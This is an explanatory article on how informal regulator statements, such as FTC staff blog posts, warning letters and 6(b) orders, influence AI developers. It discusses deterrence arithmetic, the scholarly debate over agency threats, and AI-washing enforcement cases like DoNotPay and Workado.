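# Informal regulator statements and their effect on AI developers

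## What informal regulator statements are and what law stands behind them

An informal regulator statement is a public or private message in which a government agency signals its views or intentions without creating any legal duty. Examples include speeches, blog posts by agency employees, press releases, warning letters and policy statements. Regulators in many fields use them, and in recent years they have directed many at companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI). The most important US agencies here are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising and other mistreatment of consumers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies and investment firms tell investors.

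A typical example is the FTC's *Keep your AI claims in check*, posted on the agency's business blog on 27 February 2023. Michael Atleson, a lawyer in the FTC's Division of Advertising Practices, wrote it, according to Fox Business' *FTC threatens to go after businesses that overhype AI claims*. Atleson asked advertisers of AI products four questions, which covered exaggeration, comparisons with non-AI products, foreseeable risks, and whether the product uses AI at all. He added that false or unsupported claims about how well a product works were the agency's "bread and butter".

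The post created no legal obligations. If a firm read it and kept exaggerating, and the FTC sued, the agency's lawyers would have to prove that the advertisement broke the law, just as they would against a firm that had never heard of the post. That law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and covered AI advertising before Atleson wrote the post. He did mention one real power, which is that FTC technologists can "look under the hood" in an investigation and compare the product with the claims. Demanding that kind of access takes a different legal instrument and a decision by different people.

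### Staff and Commission

The FTC has seats for five commissioners. Legally, "the Commission" means the commissioners acting by vote, however few are in office. The lawyers, economists and technologists who work under them are staff, and staff guidance is advice that staff publish without a vote of the commissioners. The law firm Cooley followed this distinction when it told clients about the 2023 post, attributing it to the advertising division's staff.

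The SEC draws the same line. In September 2018, its chairman, Jay Clayton, announced that staff views are "nonbinding and create no enforceable legal rights or obligations", the National Law Review reported. His statement covered written statements, compliance guides, letters, speeches, answers to frequently asked questions and replies to firms' requests for help. SEC rules, by contrast, have the full force of law, as Lofchie noted in a commentary on the announcement. A firm does not break the law by disregarding staff advice, but following the advice does not guarantee that the commissioners will agree with it or that the staff will not change it later.

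A single commissioner does not bind the Commission either. The FTC has attached a caveat to commissioners' individual remarks, noting that they do not necessarily reflect the views of the Commission or any other commissioner.

### From a speech to a lawsuit

The FTC's instruments run roughly as follows, from the least legal force to the most.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Do commissioners vote? | What follows if a company ignores it |
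|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | One official | No | Nothing |
| Staff post or other staff guidance | Agency employees | No | Nothing |
| Press release | The agency's press office | No, though it may report a vote | Nothing |
| Warning letter | Usually staff, sometimes the chairman | Not normally | Perhaps an investigation or lawsuit over the conduct |
| Policy statement | The Commission | Yes | Nothing directly; the Commission has said what it may pursue |
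| 6(b) order | The Commission | Yes | A court order to answer, and daily penalties |
| Civil investigative demand | A commissioner, under a Commission resolution | Yes, on the resolution | A court order to comply, then contempt of court |
| Consent order | The Commission, with the company's signature | Yes | A civil penalty for each violation |
| Rule | The Commission | Yes | Civil penalties for knowing violations, and refunds to consumers |
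| Lawsuit | The Commission | Yes | A judgment without the company's side of the story |

A speech carries the least legal weight of these statements. In March 2026, an FTC official, Mufarrige (2026), told a symposium of advertising lawyers that the agency was vigorously enforcing a federal law on online sales and subscriptions and had obtained $2.5 billion under it. The remarks created no legal duty for anyone.

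In a warning letter, a regulator tells a named company that its conduct may break the law. The FTC describes such letters as short of formal enforcement, and legal action may or may not follow. The agency typically explains why it is writing and quotes examples of the offending advertising. It calls on the company to fix the problem immediately and report back within several days. The FTC sometimes writes jointly with another agency, as it did with the Food and Drug Administration over supposed COVID-19 cures. The FTC may publish the letters, but replies usually stay private, and it will not comment on whether a company answered.

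A policy statement sets out how an agency intends to use powers it already has. The law firm note BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) ranks it as the least binding of the FTC tools it lists. Speeches and staff posts, which are not on the list, are less binding still. Unlike a staff post, a policy statement needs the commissioners' votes. The FTC's proposed statement of July 2026 on accuracy in AI systems passed 2-0, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). The FTC can also withdraw a policy statement, as it did in 2012 with its 2003 promise to seek repayment of profits only in exceptional antitrust cases.

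The more threatening of these statements do not necessarily carry more legal force. A policy statement has the whole Commission behind it but accuses no one, while a warning letter is addressed to a specific recipient but may be signed only by a staff lawyer.

The 6(b) order is the first of these instruments that is compulsory. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission order a company to file written reports or answer specific questions about its business, and the Commission can do this for a general study, without suspecting any particular company. A company that does not answer receives a notice of default and has a thirty-day grace period, after which it faces a penalty for each further day (FTC, 2025). The FTC can also use what it learns from a study to open an investigation or support one already under way (Claims Journal, 2025).

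The FTC can use a civil investigative demand, its form of subpoena in an investigation, to require documents, testimony, written answers and physical objects. The recipient may petition the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If that fails and the company still refuses, the FTC must go to a federal court to enforce it. Staff normally need a Commission resolution before they can use compulsion, as the National Law Review's *AI Enforcement Update* explains. In November 2023 the FTC voted 3-0 to pass a blanket resolution for AI, which lasts ten years and covers products that use AI, are claimed to be made with it, or are claimed to detect it. In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told the news service MLex (2026) that a company that does not respond may still face a lawsuit if the agency already has enough evidence. If the evidence falls short, Ferguson said, he will go to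 court to enforce the demand.

After an investigation, the Commission can bring a case if it has "reason to believe" that someone has violated the law. It can file a complaint before an administrative law judge inside the agency or ask a federal judge for an injunction. The commissioners review the administrative law judge's decision before any appeal reaches an outside court. Many companies instead settle through a consent order, which binds only the company that signs it. The company accepts the order's terms, usually without admitting wrongdoing, and gives up its right to challenge them in court. The public then has thirty days to comment before the Commission decides whether to make the order final.

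A rule binds everyone it covers. To make one about unfair or deceptive practices, the Commission must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, define it "with specificity", and offer hearings with some cross-examination. This process is slow, which partly explains the appeal of issuing a blog post instead.

### When a demand is also an announcement

In September 2025 the FTC (2025) sent 6(b) orders to seven companies that run AI chatbots, among them Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, after a 3-0 vote. The accompanying press release named all seven, quoted the chairman on protecting children online, and listed what the agency wanted to know, including how the firms test for harm to young users and how they make money from engagement. The orders legally required the seven companies to answer, while other chatbot developers could use the press release, an informal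 statement, to work out what the FTC might ask them next.

The FTC ordinarily keeps investigations confidential, but its policy allows disclosure when the target has already made the matter public or when the Commission decides that the public interest calls for it. The agency can therefore choose whether to confirm one. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 an FTC spokesperson confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies but declined to say more. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that two weeks later a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had issued subpoenas. The FTC did not accuse the companies of breaking the law in either statement.

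### Deception and unfairness

Nearly everything the FTC says about AI rests on two tests under Section 5. The test for deception comes from a 1983 policy statement and has three parts. First, there must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, or of a particular group if the seller aims at one, so an advertisement for children must be clear to children. Third, the point must be material, which the FTC (2016) explains in a later policy statement on advertising as likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product.

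If a company sells "AI-powered" bookkeeping but clerks do all the sorting by hand, the label is a representation that a reasonable buyer would believe. It is material if buyers choose the product or pay more because of it. The FTC does not have to prove actual injury, such as a customer losing money, as Fair (2019), an FTC attorney, notes in an outline for other lawyers. The claim also does not have to be provably false. Atleson's post treats a performance claim as deceptive if the seller lacks scientific support for it, because buyers assume that somebody checked.

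The 1983 statement also shows how influential a policy statement can become. The Commission appended it to one of its decisions in 1984, and a federal appeals court cited it with approval in 1992. It still binds no company by itself, but lawyers on both sides now argue deception cases in its terms.

A practice can be unfair without any misleading claim. Under the test that the FTC quotes in its memo, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to them or to competition do not outweigh that harm. Congress has written this test into the statute. The test suits safety cases because a chatbot can harm its users without any false advertising. The FTC would then have to show that the harm was serious, that users could not have protected themselves, and that the product's benefits do not outweigh the harm, which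 is much more than it would have to prove about an empty slogan.

### Why a first offence is usually free

The FTC does not automatically collect money when it wins a Section 5 case. Until 2021 it sought money through Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for a "permanent injunction", an order to stop. From the late 1970s, courts let the agency collect refunds and forfeited profits under that wording, and this brought in $723.2 million in fiscal year 2019.

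The Supreme Court's *AMG Capital Management, LLC, et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) ended the FTC's use of Section 13(b) to obtain refunds. Scott Tucker's companies made payday loans online. The prominent terms suggested that someone who borrowed $300 would repay $390, but the fine print renewed the loan automatically, and a borrower who missed it could pay $975. A trial court ordered Tucker to hand over $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously held that Section 13(b) did not allow this. They reasoned that the section provides for injunctions, which address future conduct, and not for refunds, which compensate for past harm. Congress had also provided for refunds separately, with conditions, in Section 19, and would have had little reason to do so if Section 13(b) already gave the agency the same money unconditionally.

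The FTC can still use Section 19, but in an ordinary deception case it must first win an administrative order, wait for the appeals to end, and then persuade a federal court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee in April, the agency accepted that the Court had read the statute correctly and asked Congress to change it.

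Unlike refunds, which repay consumers, fines punish the company, and the FTC Act allows them in only a few situations. A company can owe fines, which the Act calls civil penalties, if it violates an order that already binds it or knowingly violates a rule. Some special statutes carry their own penalties. An ordinary first breach of Section 5 usually leads only to an order to stop, and the company can be fined if it then violates that order. Two warning letters that look alike to the recipient may therefore carry different risks. When the FTC wrote to ten companies about fake reviews in late 2025, a rule already banned the practice, so the agency could threaten up to $53,088 per violation, as FoodNavigator-USA's *FTC warns about ‘fake reviews’ in letters that could portend enforcement push* (2026) reported. The FTC could not truthfully threaten such fines in a letter about exaggerated AI claims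 that relied only on Section 5.

One kind of FTC letter does change the recipient's legal position. If the FTC has found a practice unlawful in a litigated administrative case, it can seek fines from other companies that later do the same thing, provided they had "actual knowledge" of the finding. It usually proves knowledge by showing that it sent them a copy or synopsis of the finding. Such a notice need not accuse the recipient of anything. *FTC Blankets Companies With Warning Letters Over Endorsements and Reviews*, a post by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes the agency reviving this long-dormant power after it lost the *AMG* case. Atleson's blog post could not expose companies to fines in this way because it reported no litigated finding.

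### The SEC and the states

The SEC works under fewer of these restraints. Its antifraud rules forbid false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, so they cover a company that invents an AI product to attract shareholders. The Marketing Rule also bars investment advisers from advertising a material fact without a reasonable basis for believing they could substantiate it if the SEC asked. An adviser that advertises AI-driven stock picking therefore needs to actually use AI to pick stocks. The SEC can seek a fine the first time it brings a case against a firm. Atleson (2025), in *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases*, observed that the SEC was still pursuing AI washing, the practice of overstating or inventing a use of AI, and that the states might do more.

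Every state has its own consumer-protection statute, and many of these closely copy Section 5. State attorneys general enforce them, and many can seek civil penalties for a first violation. This makes states useful partners for the FTC, whose power to seek such penalties is more limited. In April 2026 the FTC and Maryland's attorney general settled a joint case against Lindsay Automotive Group, a chain of car dealerships, over deceptive prices. More than $75 million in charges may qualify for refunds, and Maryland will administer both the refunds and the civil penalty.

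## How a statement without legal force changes what a company does

A regulator's blog post can change a company's behaviour for three reasons. The company may learn how existing law applies to its product (information). It may conclude that the agency is now more likely to take action against it (threat). Or it may worry about how customers, investors and journalists will react (publicity). One post can have all three effects, though often on different companies.

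Information matters most to companies that want to obey the law but do not know what it requires. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Warns* (2023), a law firm's note to clients about Atleson's post, explained that the familiar principles of honest marketing also apply to AI. Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, based on interviews with 135 officials, industry lawyers, executives and campaigners in eight fields of regulation, provides the fullest evidence on why firms follow advice that they may legally ignore. One interviewee, David Vladeck, a former director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said that small makers of phone apps wanted to comply but mostly did not know the law. He said that suing some of them taught the others nothing, so the FTC did better to reach out to them. Rubin's *Uncovering the Hidden World of Administrative Guidance* (2022), a review of Parrillo's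 study, concluded that firms want clarity above all. One informant said, "Tell [me] what I can do and what I can't do," and promised to build a business model inside those limits.

A company that already knows its advertisement is false learns nothing from such a post, but the post may still frighten it. Freshfields' *The FTC Cautions that Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) described Atleson's post as "more of a warning than guidance". WilmerHale's *FTC Warns Companies About AI Claims* told clients that the post and recent enforcement showed the agency was serious about this area.

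Publicity can change what a company does even if the company's view of the law stays the same. Fox Business ran a headline about the FTC threatening to go after businesses, and the trade publication Marketing Dive called the post a "warning shot". Atleson named no company, so the post did little to embarrass any particular one. A letter or press release that names a company can hurt it much more. Parrillo reviewed studies of how share prices react to news of an investigation or enforcement action. When the alleged misconduct harmed people who do not deal with the company, as pollution usually does, the share price fell by about as much as the penalties and damages that followed. When it harmed customers or investors, the fall was often much larger, and in SEC accounting fraud cases it was about seven times the eventual payments. AI washing misleads customers and investors, so a listed company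 that a regulator accuses of it by name has reason to fear the larger loss. A start-up with no share price and little reputation has less to fear.

### How a blog post reaches a product team

Few product managers read the FTC's business blog, but law firms do. WilmerHale wrote to clients about Atleson's post three days after it appeared, Arnold & Porter after eight days and Freshfields after nine. Cooley's *FTC Warns to Keep Your AI Claims in Check* pointed out that earlier FTC advice on AI had concentrated on biased or discriminatory tools, while this post dealt with whether the tools worked as advertised. Kelley Drye's *FTC Reminds Advertisers to Keep AI Claims in Check* set out Atleson's four questions as a numbered list and added practical advice, such as disclosing any material limitations. A marketing reviewer can work from that list without reading the original post or knowing that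 it had no legal force.

Law firms also sell the advice that such alerts prompt clients to seek. In workplace safety, people on both sides told Parrillo that outside lawyers and trade associations, more than employers, drove the opposition to agency guidance. One safety advocate accused them of stirring up an unfounded fear of inspectors. A company that learns of a warning only through its law firm may therefore overestimate the danger.

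In a large company, the alert usually goes to people whose job is to avoid trouble. Parrillo found that compliance officers often pay little attention to whether a policy is a binding rule or staff advice. A former senior Federal Reserve official told him that they "don't care" which it is, because they only want to know what they have to do. A law firm partner said that in drug companies "compliance" no longer meant following the law but "doing what the agency wants you to do". Another lawyer, who worked with appliance makers, saw compliance staff at odds with more aggressive marketing staff, and in-house lawyers who were more cautious than either. Most of these accounts come from medicine and banking, where agencies inspect companies or approve their products. A young AI company may have no compliance staff.

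A regulator's warning can affect companies that never saw it, through the contracts they sign. Parrillo describes small medical practices that hire billing companies, which study the official guidance on Medicare and follow it on the doctors' behalf. Similarly, a hospital that buys an AI diagnostic tool could ask the seller to promise that it has evidence for its accuracy claims. An insurer that would pay a company's legal costs in an advertising dispute also has reason to ask how the company checks its claims. Contracts and insurance applications seldom become public, so it is hard to know how often AI companies face either request.

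Private plaintiffs cannot sue under Section 5, but consumers can sue under many state laws, and their lawyers can quote an FTC post to argue that the company had notice. State attorneys general can do the same. Three people told Parrillo that a warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could prompt suits by states or consumers. A former senior FDA official added that such consumer suits hurt small companies but that big food brands could handle them. Parrillo is unsure how much these suits deter companies. States imposed $3.5 billion in penalties on drug companies from 2008 to 2015, less than a sixth of what the federal government imposed.

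### The arithmetic of a warning

A simple inequality describes the threat mechanism. A company makes a risky claim if

G > p × L

where G is what it expects to gain from the claim, p is its own estimate of the probability that someone will take action, and L is its total loss if they do. An executive at a drug manufacturer gave Parrillo nearly the same formula, multiplying the "probability" of enforcement by the "damage" to the business.

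A regulator's statement can change what a company does by raising its estimate of the chance of enforcement, even when the law and the penalty stay the same. In an example with invented numbers, a company expects to gain $2 million by advertising that its AI catches 99% of billing errors, which it has never tested. If the FTC acts, the company will lose $50 million in legal fees, refunds, lost customers and follow-on lawsuits. The company first puts the probability of action at 1%, so its expected loss is $500,000 and it makes the claim. Then the FTC publishes a post about exaggerated AI claims, and the company raises its estimate to 5%. The expected loss is now $2.5 million, so it drops the claim. The break-even probability is 4%, since 4% of $50 million is $2 million.

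If the total loss, L, were only $225,000, the company would come out $1,775,000 ahead even if it were certain of being caught, so no warning could deter it. L may be that low for a small firm with no reputation to lose, since a first breach of Section 5 rarely brings a fine.

L depends on more than the official penalty. Parrillo separates the cost of a proceeding, whatever its result, from the chance of losing and the sanction. So L = C + v × S, where C is that cost, v is the probability that the agency proves a violation, and S is the total loss that follows if it does. The $50 million might consist of C = $10 million, v = 80% and S = $50 million. Former officials told Parrillo that C alone puts pressure on companies, because managers have to attend to the case instead of the business.

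The same arithmetic can lead a company to drop an honest claim. Suppose a true, well-supported claim is worth $300,000 to the company, which sees a 1% chance that the FTC will act against it by mistake. If it would again lose $50 million, its expected loss is $500,000 and it doesn't make the claim. This is a chilling effect, because the claim was legal and would have been useful to buyers. The example assumes that a mistaken case costs the company as much as a deserved one. If good evidence cuts v to 10%, L falls to $15 million and the expected loss to $150,000, and the company makes the claim. The size of the chilling effect therefore depends partly on what it costs to be investigated and cleared, and partly on how precisely the agency describes what it objects to, since a vague warning raises p for honest and dishonest sellers alike. A later section covers how often companies behave this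 way.

An agency often cannot deter more by threatening a harsher sanction. *When Agencies Go Nuclear* (Daniels, 2012) explains that some agencies have a "regulatory nuke", a sanction strong enough to wreck a company or shake the economy, that politics prevents them from using except in extreme situations. In the inequality, L is enormous but p is close to zero. A threat to force a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users off the market would probably fall into this category. By contrast, the US health department excludes three to four thousand people and firms a year from federal healthcare programmes, and several hospitals have closed as a result. Parrillo judges the threat of exclusion credible because the department carries it out.

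The inequality also treats a company as one decision-maker. In practice, the salesperson who gains from the claim and the lawyer who would be blamed for it are different people, and what the company does may depend on which of them makes the final decision.

### Why warnings wear off

A company can judge whether an agency means what it says by watching what the agency does next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company thinks the FTC is equally likely to be serious or only talking. It puts its own chance of facing action at 9% if the FTC is serious and 1% if not. The average is 5%, as in the earlier example, which was enough to make the company drop the false claim. The company also thinks a serious FTC would have a 70% chance of suing some AI seller within a year, compared with 10% for an FTC that was only talking.

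A year goes by without a case. The chance of that was 90% if the FTC was only talking and 30% if it was serious, so by Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability on new evidence, the company lowers its estimate that the FTC is serious to 25%. It now puts the chance of action against itself at 3% and its expected loss at $1.5 million, so it goes back to the $2 million claim. After a second year without a case, it puts the chance that the FTC is serious at 10%. If the FTC had sued someone during the first year, the company would have raised that estimate to 87.5% and its estimate of action against itself to 8%. One lawsuit can therefore keep a warning credible to companies that the agency never contacts.

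A telecommunications case shows how little enforcement this can take. In 2004 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gave a speech telling internet providers to respect four freedoms of their users, including the freedom to run the applications they chose. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. The company settled in less than a month and paid $15,000. Brito, who deplores the episode, says in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* that the rest of the industry got the message.

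The FTC's general guidance starts with less leverage than many agencies' guidance because the FTC does not approve products before sale, and most companies never deal with it unless it investigates them. Vladeck recalled suing about 25 debt-settlement firms while many other scams continued, because the chances of getting caught were "pretty low". The situation improved only when the FTC finished a binding rule that made cases quick to win. He also thought that guidance rarely raised standards among reputable advertisers, since the FTC tends to win only against companies that fall below a norm their industry already accepts. He made an exception for the 2009 guidance on endorsements, which restored an old norm that social media had disrupted.

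Warnings about exaggerated AI claims resemble that exception, because advertisers already accepted that they need evidence for their claims. Vladeck's reasoning suggests that warnings about chatbot safety will work less well, because the industry has no settled norm on the practices they recommend. But the largest AI developers now answer FTC orders and subpoenas, so they have more continuing contact with the agency than most of the businesses Vladeck had in mind, and more reason to care what its officials say.

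### Threats in place of rules

Legal scholars have mostly seen government by threat as a way to avoid proper procedure, but *Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011) defended it for certain industries. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, counted as threats the warning letters, speeches, interpretations and private meetings in which an agency signals that it may take action over what a company is doing or planning. He excluded studies and general guidelines that carry no such warning. He assumed that courts would not enforce the threats and asked when an agency should use them anyway.

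1. When a technology or business model is new, the facts are unclear and keep changing, so an agency cannot predict well which practices will turn out to be harmful.
2. A rule made at that stage turns a guess into law that will probably last a long time, and court challenges add a long period of uncertainty.
3. If the agency does nothing, companies settle their norms and business models without the public having any say.
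4. A threat is quick and flexible. It shows companies where the agency has concerns, the agency can usually withdraw it, and a company that disagrees can refuse and see what happens.
5. A threat is therefore better than either a rule or silence while the industry is changing fast. Once it has settled down the facts are clearer, and the agency should normally use formal procedures.

Wu accepts that agencies can abuse threats, for example to get round explicit limits set by Congress, and that his argument depends on "faith that agencies will be good proxies for the public's interest".

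AI meets Wu's condition of rapid change about as well as any industry could, but not every AI question is uncertain in the way his argument requires. The FTC can tell that an untested accuracy figure misleads buyers without predicting how the technology will develop, and a binding law already forbids such claims. Chatbots that act as companions to teenagers fit the argument better. Nobody knew at first how much harm they would do or which safeguards would work. The products also change within months, while the FTC's rulemaking procedure is slow.

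Jerry Brito, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, replied that Wu had set up a false choice. An agency that lacks facts can gather them through inquiries, investigations and workshops, and it can open a rulemaking and later abandon it. The FTC took the first approach when it sent 6(b) orders to chatbot companies. Brito's reply is incomplete because companies keep building while the agency studies, which is the period Wu worries about. But it shows that an agency facing a new AI product has more options than Wu allowed.

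Brito's better point is that an agency that understands an industry too poorly to write a good rule also understands it too poorly to issue a good threat. Wu implies that a mistaken threat does less harm than a mistaken rule. Brito replies that agencies will then make more mistakes, and that a threat only works if it changes what companies do, in which case a mistaken one does damage. The honest claim worth $300,000 is a small example of that damage. Brito also doubts that agencies readily withdraw threats, since they have reputations to protect.

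Brito's deepest objection is that agency threats undermine the rule of law. Quoting the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that people can plan only if government acts under rules "fixed and announced beforehand". When agencies rely on threats, companies have to guess what officials want, and officials don't have to justify it. Wu had ended his essay with a joke about the methods of Don Corleone in *The Godfather*, and Brito takes the comparison seriously. Madison River paid before courts held that the FCC had no authority over the internet conduct that Powell's speech covered.

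Brito's main case study is Buckyballs, a desk toy of small magnets that went on sale in 2009. The Consumer Product Safety Commission became concerned after reports of children swallowing the magnets. The company changed its labels, added warnings and agreed to a recall. Brito blames the commission's threats for the company's eventual closure, but admits that this is a single anecdote. The commission also filed a formal complaint in 2012, so the pressure was not purely informal, and the injuries to children were real.

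The rule-of-law objection is weak against Atleson's post, because a court that applied Section 5 to an AI advertisement would be applying a rule that Congress enacted decades ago. It is stronger against a speech urging developers to adopt a particular age check that no statute mentions, since that speech would be much closer to Powell's. The objection is strongest when officials threaten to use powers unrelated to the conduct they dislike. Lawfare has described how the Trump administration threatened universities' grants and tax status, among other targets, and then obtained supposedly voluntary agreements. Wu would presumably call this abuse, but as Brito points out, his guidelines against abuse have no enforcement mechanism.

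### When a temporary threat becomes permanent

Brito fears that threats give regulators too much power, while Nathan Cortez, a law professor, worries that they leave regulators with too little. *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez 2014) argues that an agency that begins with flexible threats may never move beyond them. The provisional approach becomes a weak default, companies build around it, and the agency often reconsiders only after a tragedy or other large failure.

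Cortez's example is the FDA's treatment of computerised medical devices. About 25 years before he wrote, the agency took an approach much like the one Wu describes, but its threats became outdated as computing was transformed. He contrasts the FDA with the FCC, which also started with threats about the internet but later turned them into binding rules and enforcement. He advises agencies to use threats only briefly, as a step towards binding law. An agency that fears acting too early can instead vary the timing of its rules or experiment with other ways of enforcing them. A later paper by Cortez, *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, found the agency beginning to experiment with frameworks designed for software, including AI and machine learning.

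The FCC is a weaker model than Cortez suggests, because making a threat binding does not help much if the agency lacks the power to do it. Powell spoke in 2004. In 2010 a court threw out the FCC's attempt to enforce its internet policy against the cable company Comcast, and the agency adopted formal rules only later that year. A court struck down most of those rules in 2014.

The danger Cortez describes is small for AI advertising, because the underlying law binds companies whether or not the FTC keeps issuing warnings. It is greater for chatbot design, because if officials express concern for years and no rule or court decision follows, the safeguards that companies happened to choose become the standard. The FTC would also find his remedy hard to follow because it makes rules slowly. Realistically, it can only follow up a warning by bringing individual cases or waiting for Congress and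 the states to legislate.

### Pressure that outsiders cannot see

The threats described so far have mostly been to enforce an existing law, but officials can also threaten to make a new one. Ramiro Álvarez Ugarte, a researcher at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, studies such threats, mainly against internet companies, in *Ruling by bullying* (2026). He defines them much more broadly than Wu, counting any statement or action by an official with regulatory power that expresses or implies a wish that the company would change its conduct, even if the official never mentions a consequence. He includes the studies and guidelines that Wu excluded, because they can form part of a threatening pattern. He also does not assume that threats are bad, since he regards them as part of the ordinary conversation that comes before legislation.

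When a company faces a possible law, it compares the cost of doing what the official wants with the cost of that law, multiplied by how much its cooperation reduces the chance of the law passing. One firm among thousands can hardly affect that chance, but a few dominant firms can. Álvarez Ugarte gives concentration as one reason why large internet platforms respond to pressure. Another is that laws shield them from liability for what their users post, and legislators can take that protection away. In his account, companies often act before anyone forces them to. After the US Congress dropped two online piracy bills, SOPA and PIPA, large internet companies voluntarily adopted some of the bills' provisions.

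Much of this pressure happens in private. Álvarez Ugarte examined 92 events from 2021 that a trial court had described in *Missouri v. Biden*, a lawsuit over government pressure on social media companies. Of these, 51 were emails, 14 were meetings, two were calls and 23 were public statements of some kind. The proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the plaintiffs were looking for private messages, and critics have accused the trial court of misrepresenting some of those messages. The Supreme Court found the evidence insufficient. US courts draw a constitutional line between persuasion and coercion, but Álvarez Ugarte thinks they cannot enforce it well when companies rarely sue and outsiders see so little of the pressure.

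His broad definition covers actions in AI that Wu's misses. The FTC's orders to chatbot companies opened a study and accused nobody, so Wu probably would not count them as a threat, but a developer could reasonably read them as a sign of what the agency wanted. The explanation of why companies give in applies less well to AI. It is unclear whether the liability shield for users' posts protects text that a company's own model writes, so a threat to remove it may put less pressure on AI developers than on social media companies. But the most capable models also come from a small number of firms, and officials can still threaten them with antitrust cases, data protection law or new disclosure duties.

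Álvarez Ugarte proposes that officials keep records of their communications with companies and disclose them regularly. Outsiders could then check whether an AI company's "voluntary" safety measure followed an official's request. Disclosure would be harder for some AI matters than for social media posts, since officials and developers also discuss security flaws that neither would want to publish.

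## Warnings about exaggerated AI claims and the cases that followed

Atleson's February 2023 post is useful for judging what a warning adds, because within three years the FTC had brought cases about most of what he described. The SEC gave investment firms a similar warning and fined two of them within months. Both agencies were enforcing laws that already banned false claims, so they could have brought the same cases without the warnings.

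Atleson explained his four questions in the FTC post. He wrote that a performance claim is deceptive if it holds only for certain users or under certain conditions. A seller who says that an AI product beats a non-AI one needs adequate proof, and should drop the claim if such proof is impossible to get. A seller also has to know a product's reasonably foreseeable risks before launch, and cannot avoid responsibility by blaming an outside developer or calling the technology a "black box". A company that merely used an AI tool while developing a product should not advertise the product as AI-powered. Atleson added that earlier FTC guidance had already told companies not to overpromise.

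### Operation AI Comply

On 25 September 2024, nineteen months after the post, the FTC (2024) announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Lina Khan, the Democrat who then chaired the agency, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles With DoNotPay as Part of AI Enforcement Operation* (2024) described the sweep as a follow-up to the February 2023 guidance.

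Three of the five cases were conventional business-opportunity schemes that had added AI to the sales pitch. Ascend Ecom charged customers tens of thousands of dollars to set up online stores, and tens of thousands more for inventory, promising that its AI tools would soon earn them thousands a month. The FTC put the losses at at least $25 million. Ecommerce Empire Builders sold training for almost $2,000 and ready-made stores for up to $35,000. FBA Machine, which promised a "7-figure business", cost its customers more than $15.9 million. Federal courts temporarily halted all three schemes and placed them under receivers.

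FTC lawyer Ensor (2024) called these three "oldies but not-so-goodies" in *Operation AI Comply*, a blog post published the same day. Even without any mention of AI in its complaints, the FTC would have had strong cases about invented earnings, refused refunds and customers bullied over bad reviews. It had also sued FBA Machine in June, three months before it presented that case as one of five in a sweep.

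The fourth case was against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce unlimited fake customer reviews. The FTC objected to what the tool did, not to how Rytr advertised it, and later reversed itself. The fifth case, against DoNotPay, was much closer to Atleson's examples.

### Claims that outran the product

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It told consumers they could sue for assault without a lawyer and produce valid legal documents in no time. It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of possible legal violations using only the customer's email address, and said this could save $125,000 in legal fees.

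According to the FTC's complaint, the company never tested whether its chatbot's work matched that of a human lawyer, and it employed no lawyers who could have judged. Section 5 treats a performance claim as deceptive if the company has no support for it when making it, so the agency did not have to prove that the chatbot's documents were bad.

DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement, and to stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The FTC told public commenters that the order covers claims about any professional service, so the company could not make the same unsupported claims about an AI accountant. The commissioners approved the final order 5-0 on 16 January 2025, days before Khan gave up the chair. The FTC announced it in February under her Republican successor, Andrew Ferguson.

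Ferguson had voted for the case as a commissioner. In a statement that Atleson quotes, he wrote that businesses exploiting media hype to cheat people "should expect a knock on the door". The FTC brought a clearer case of exaggeration in April 2025, three months after he became chairman. Workado had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. Chris Mufarrige, the FTC's consumer protection director, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The agency alleged that independent testing on general-purpose text found it to be 53 percent accurate.

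According to the FTC's complaint, as summarised in the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed that its detector was over 98 percent accurate across all types of text. Workado told customers it had developed the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing. Such a detector might do well on student essays and fail on a marketing blog. Atleson had this situation in mind when he warned about claims that hold only under certain conditions.

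The Workado case is the closest match between a specific warning and a specific case. In July 2023 the FTC published a blog post on suspicious marketing claims for tools that spot AI-generated content, and Ensor put it on her reading list for businesses in 2024. The Workado complaint followed 21 months after the post. The final order, which the FTC approved 3-0 in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about its detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement, and report to the agency once a year for four years. The order did not require any payment.

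A company reading the order would still not know how much testing is enough. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a note to clients, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims was still developing and would probably involve information about both how a model was tested and how it was trained.

### Better than a metal detector, better than a salesman

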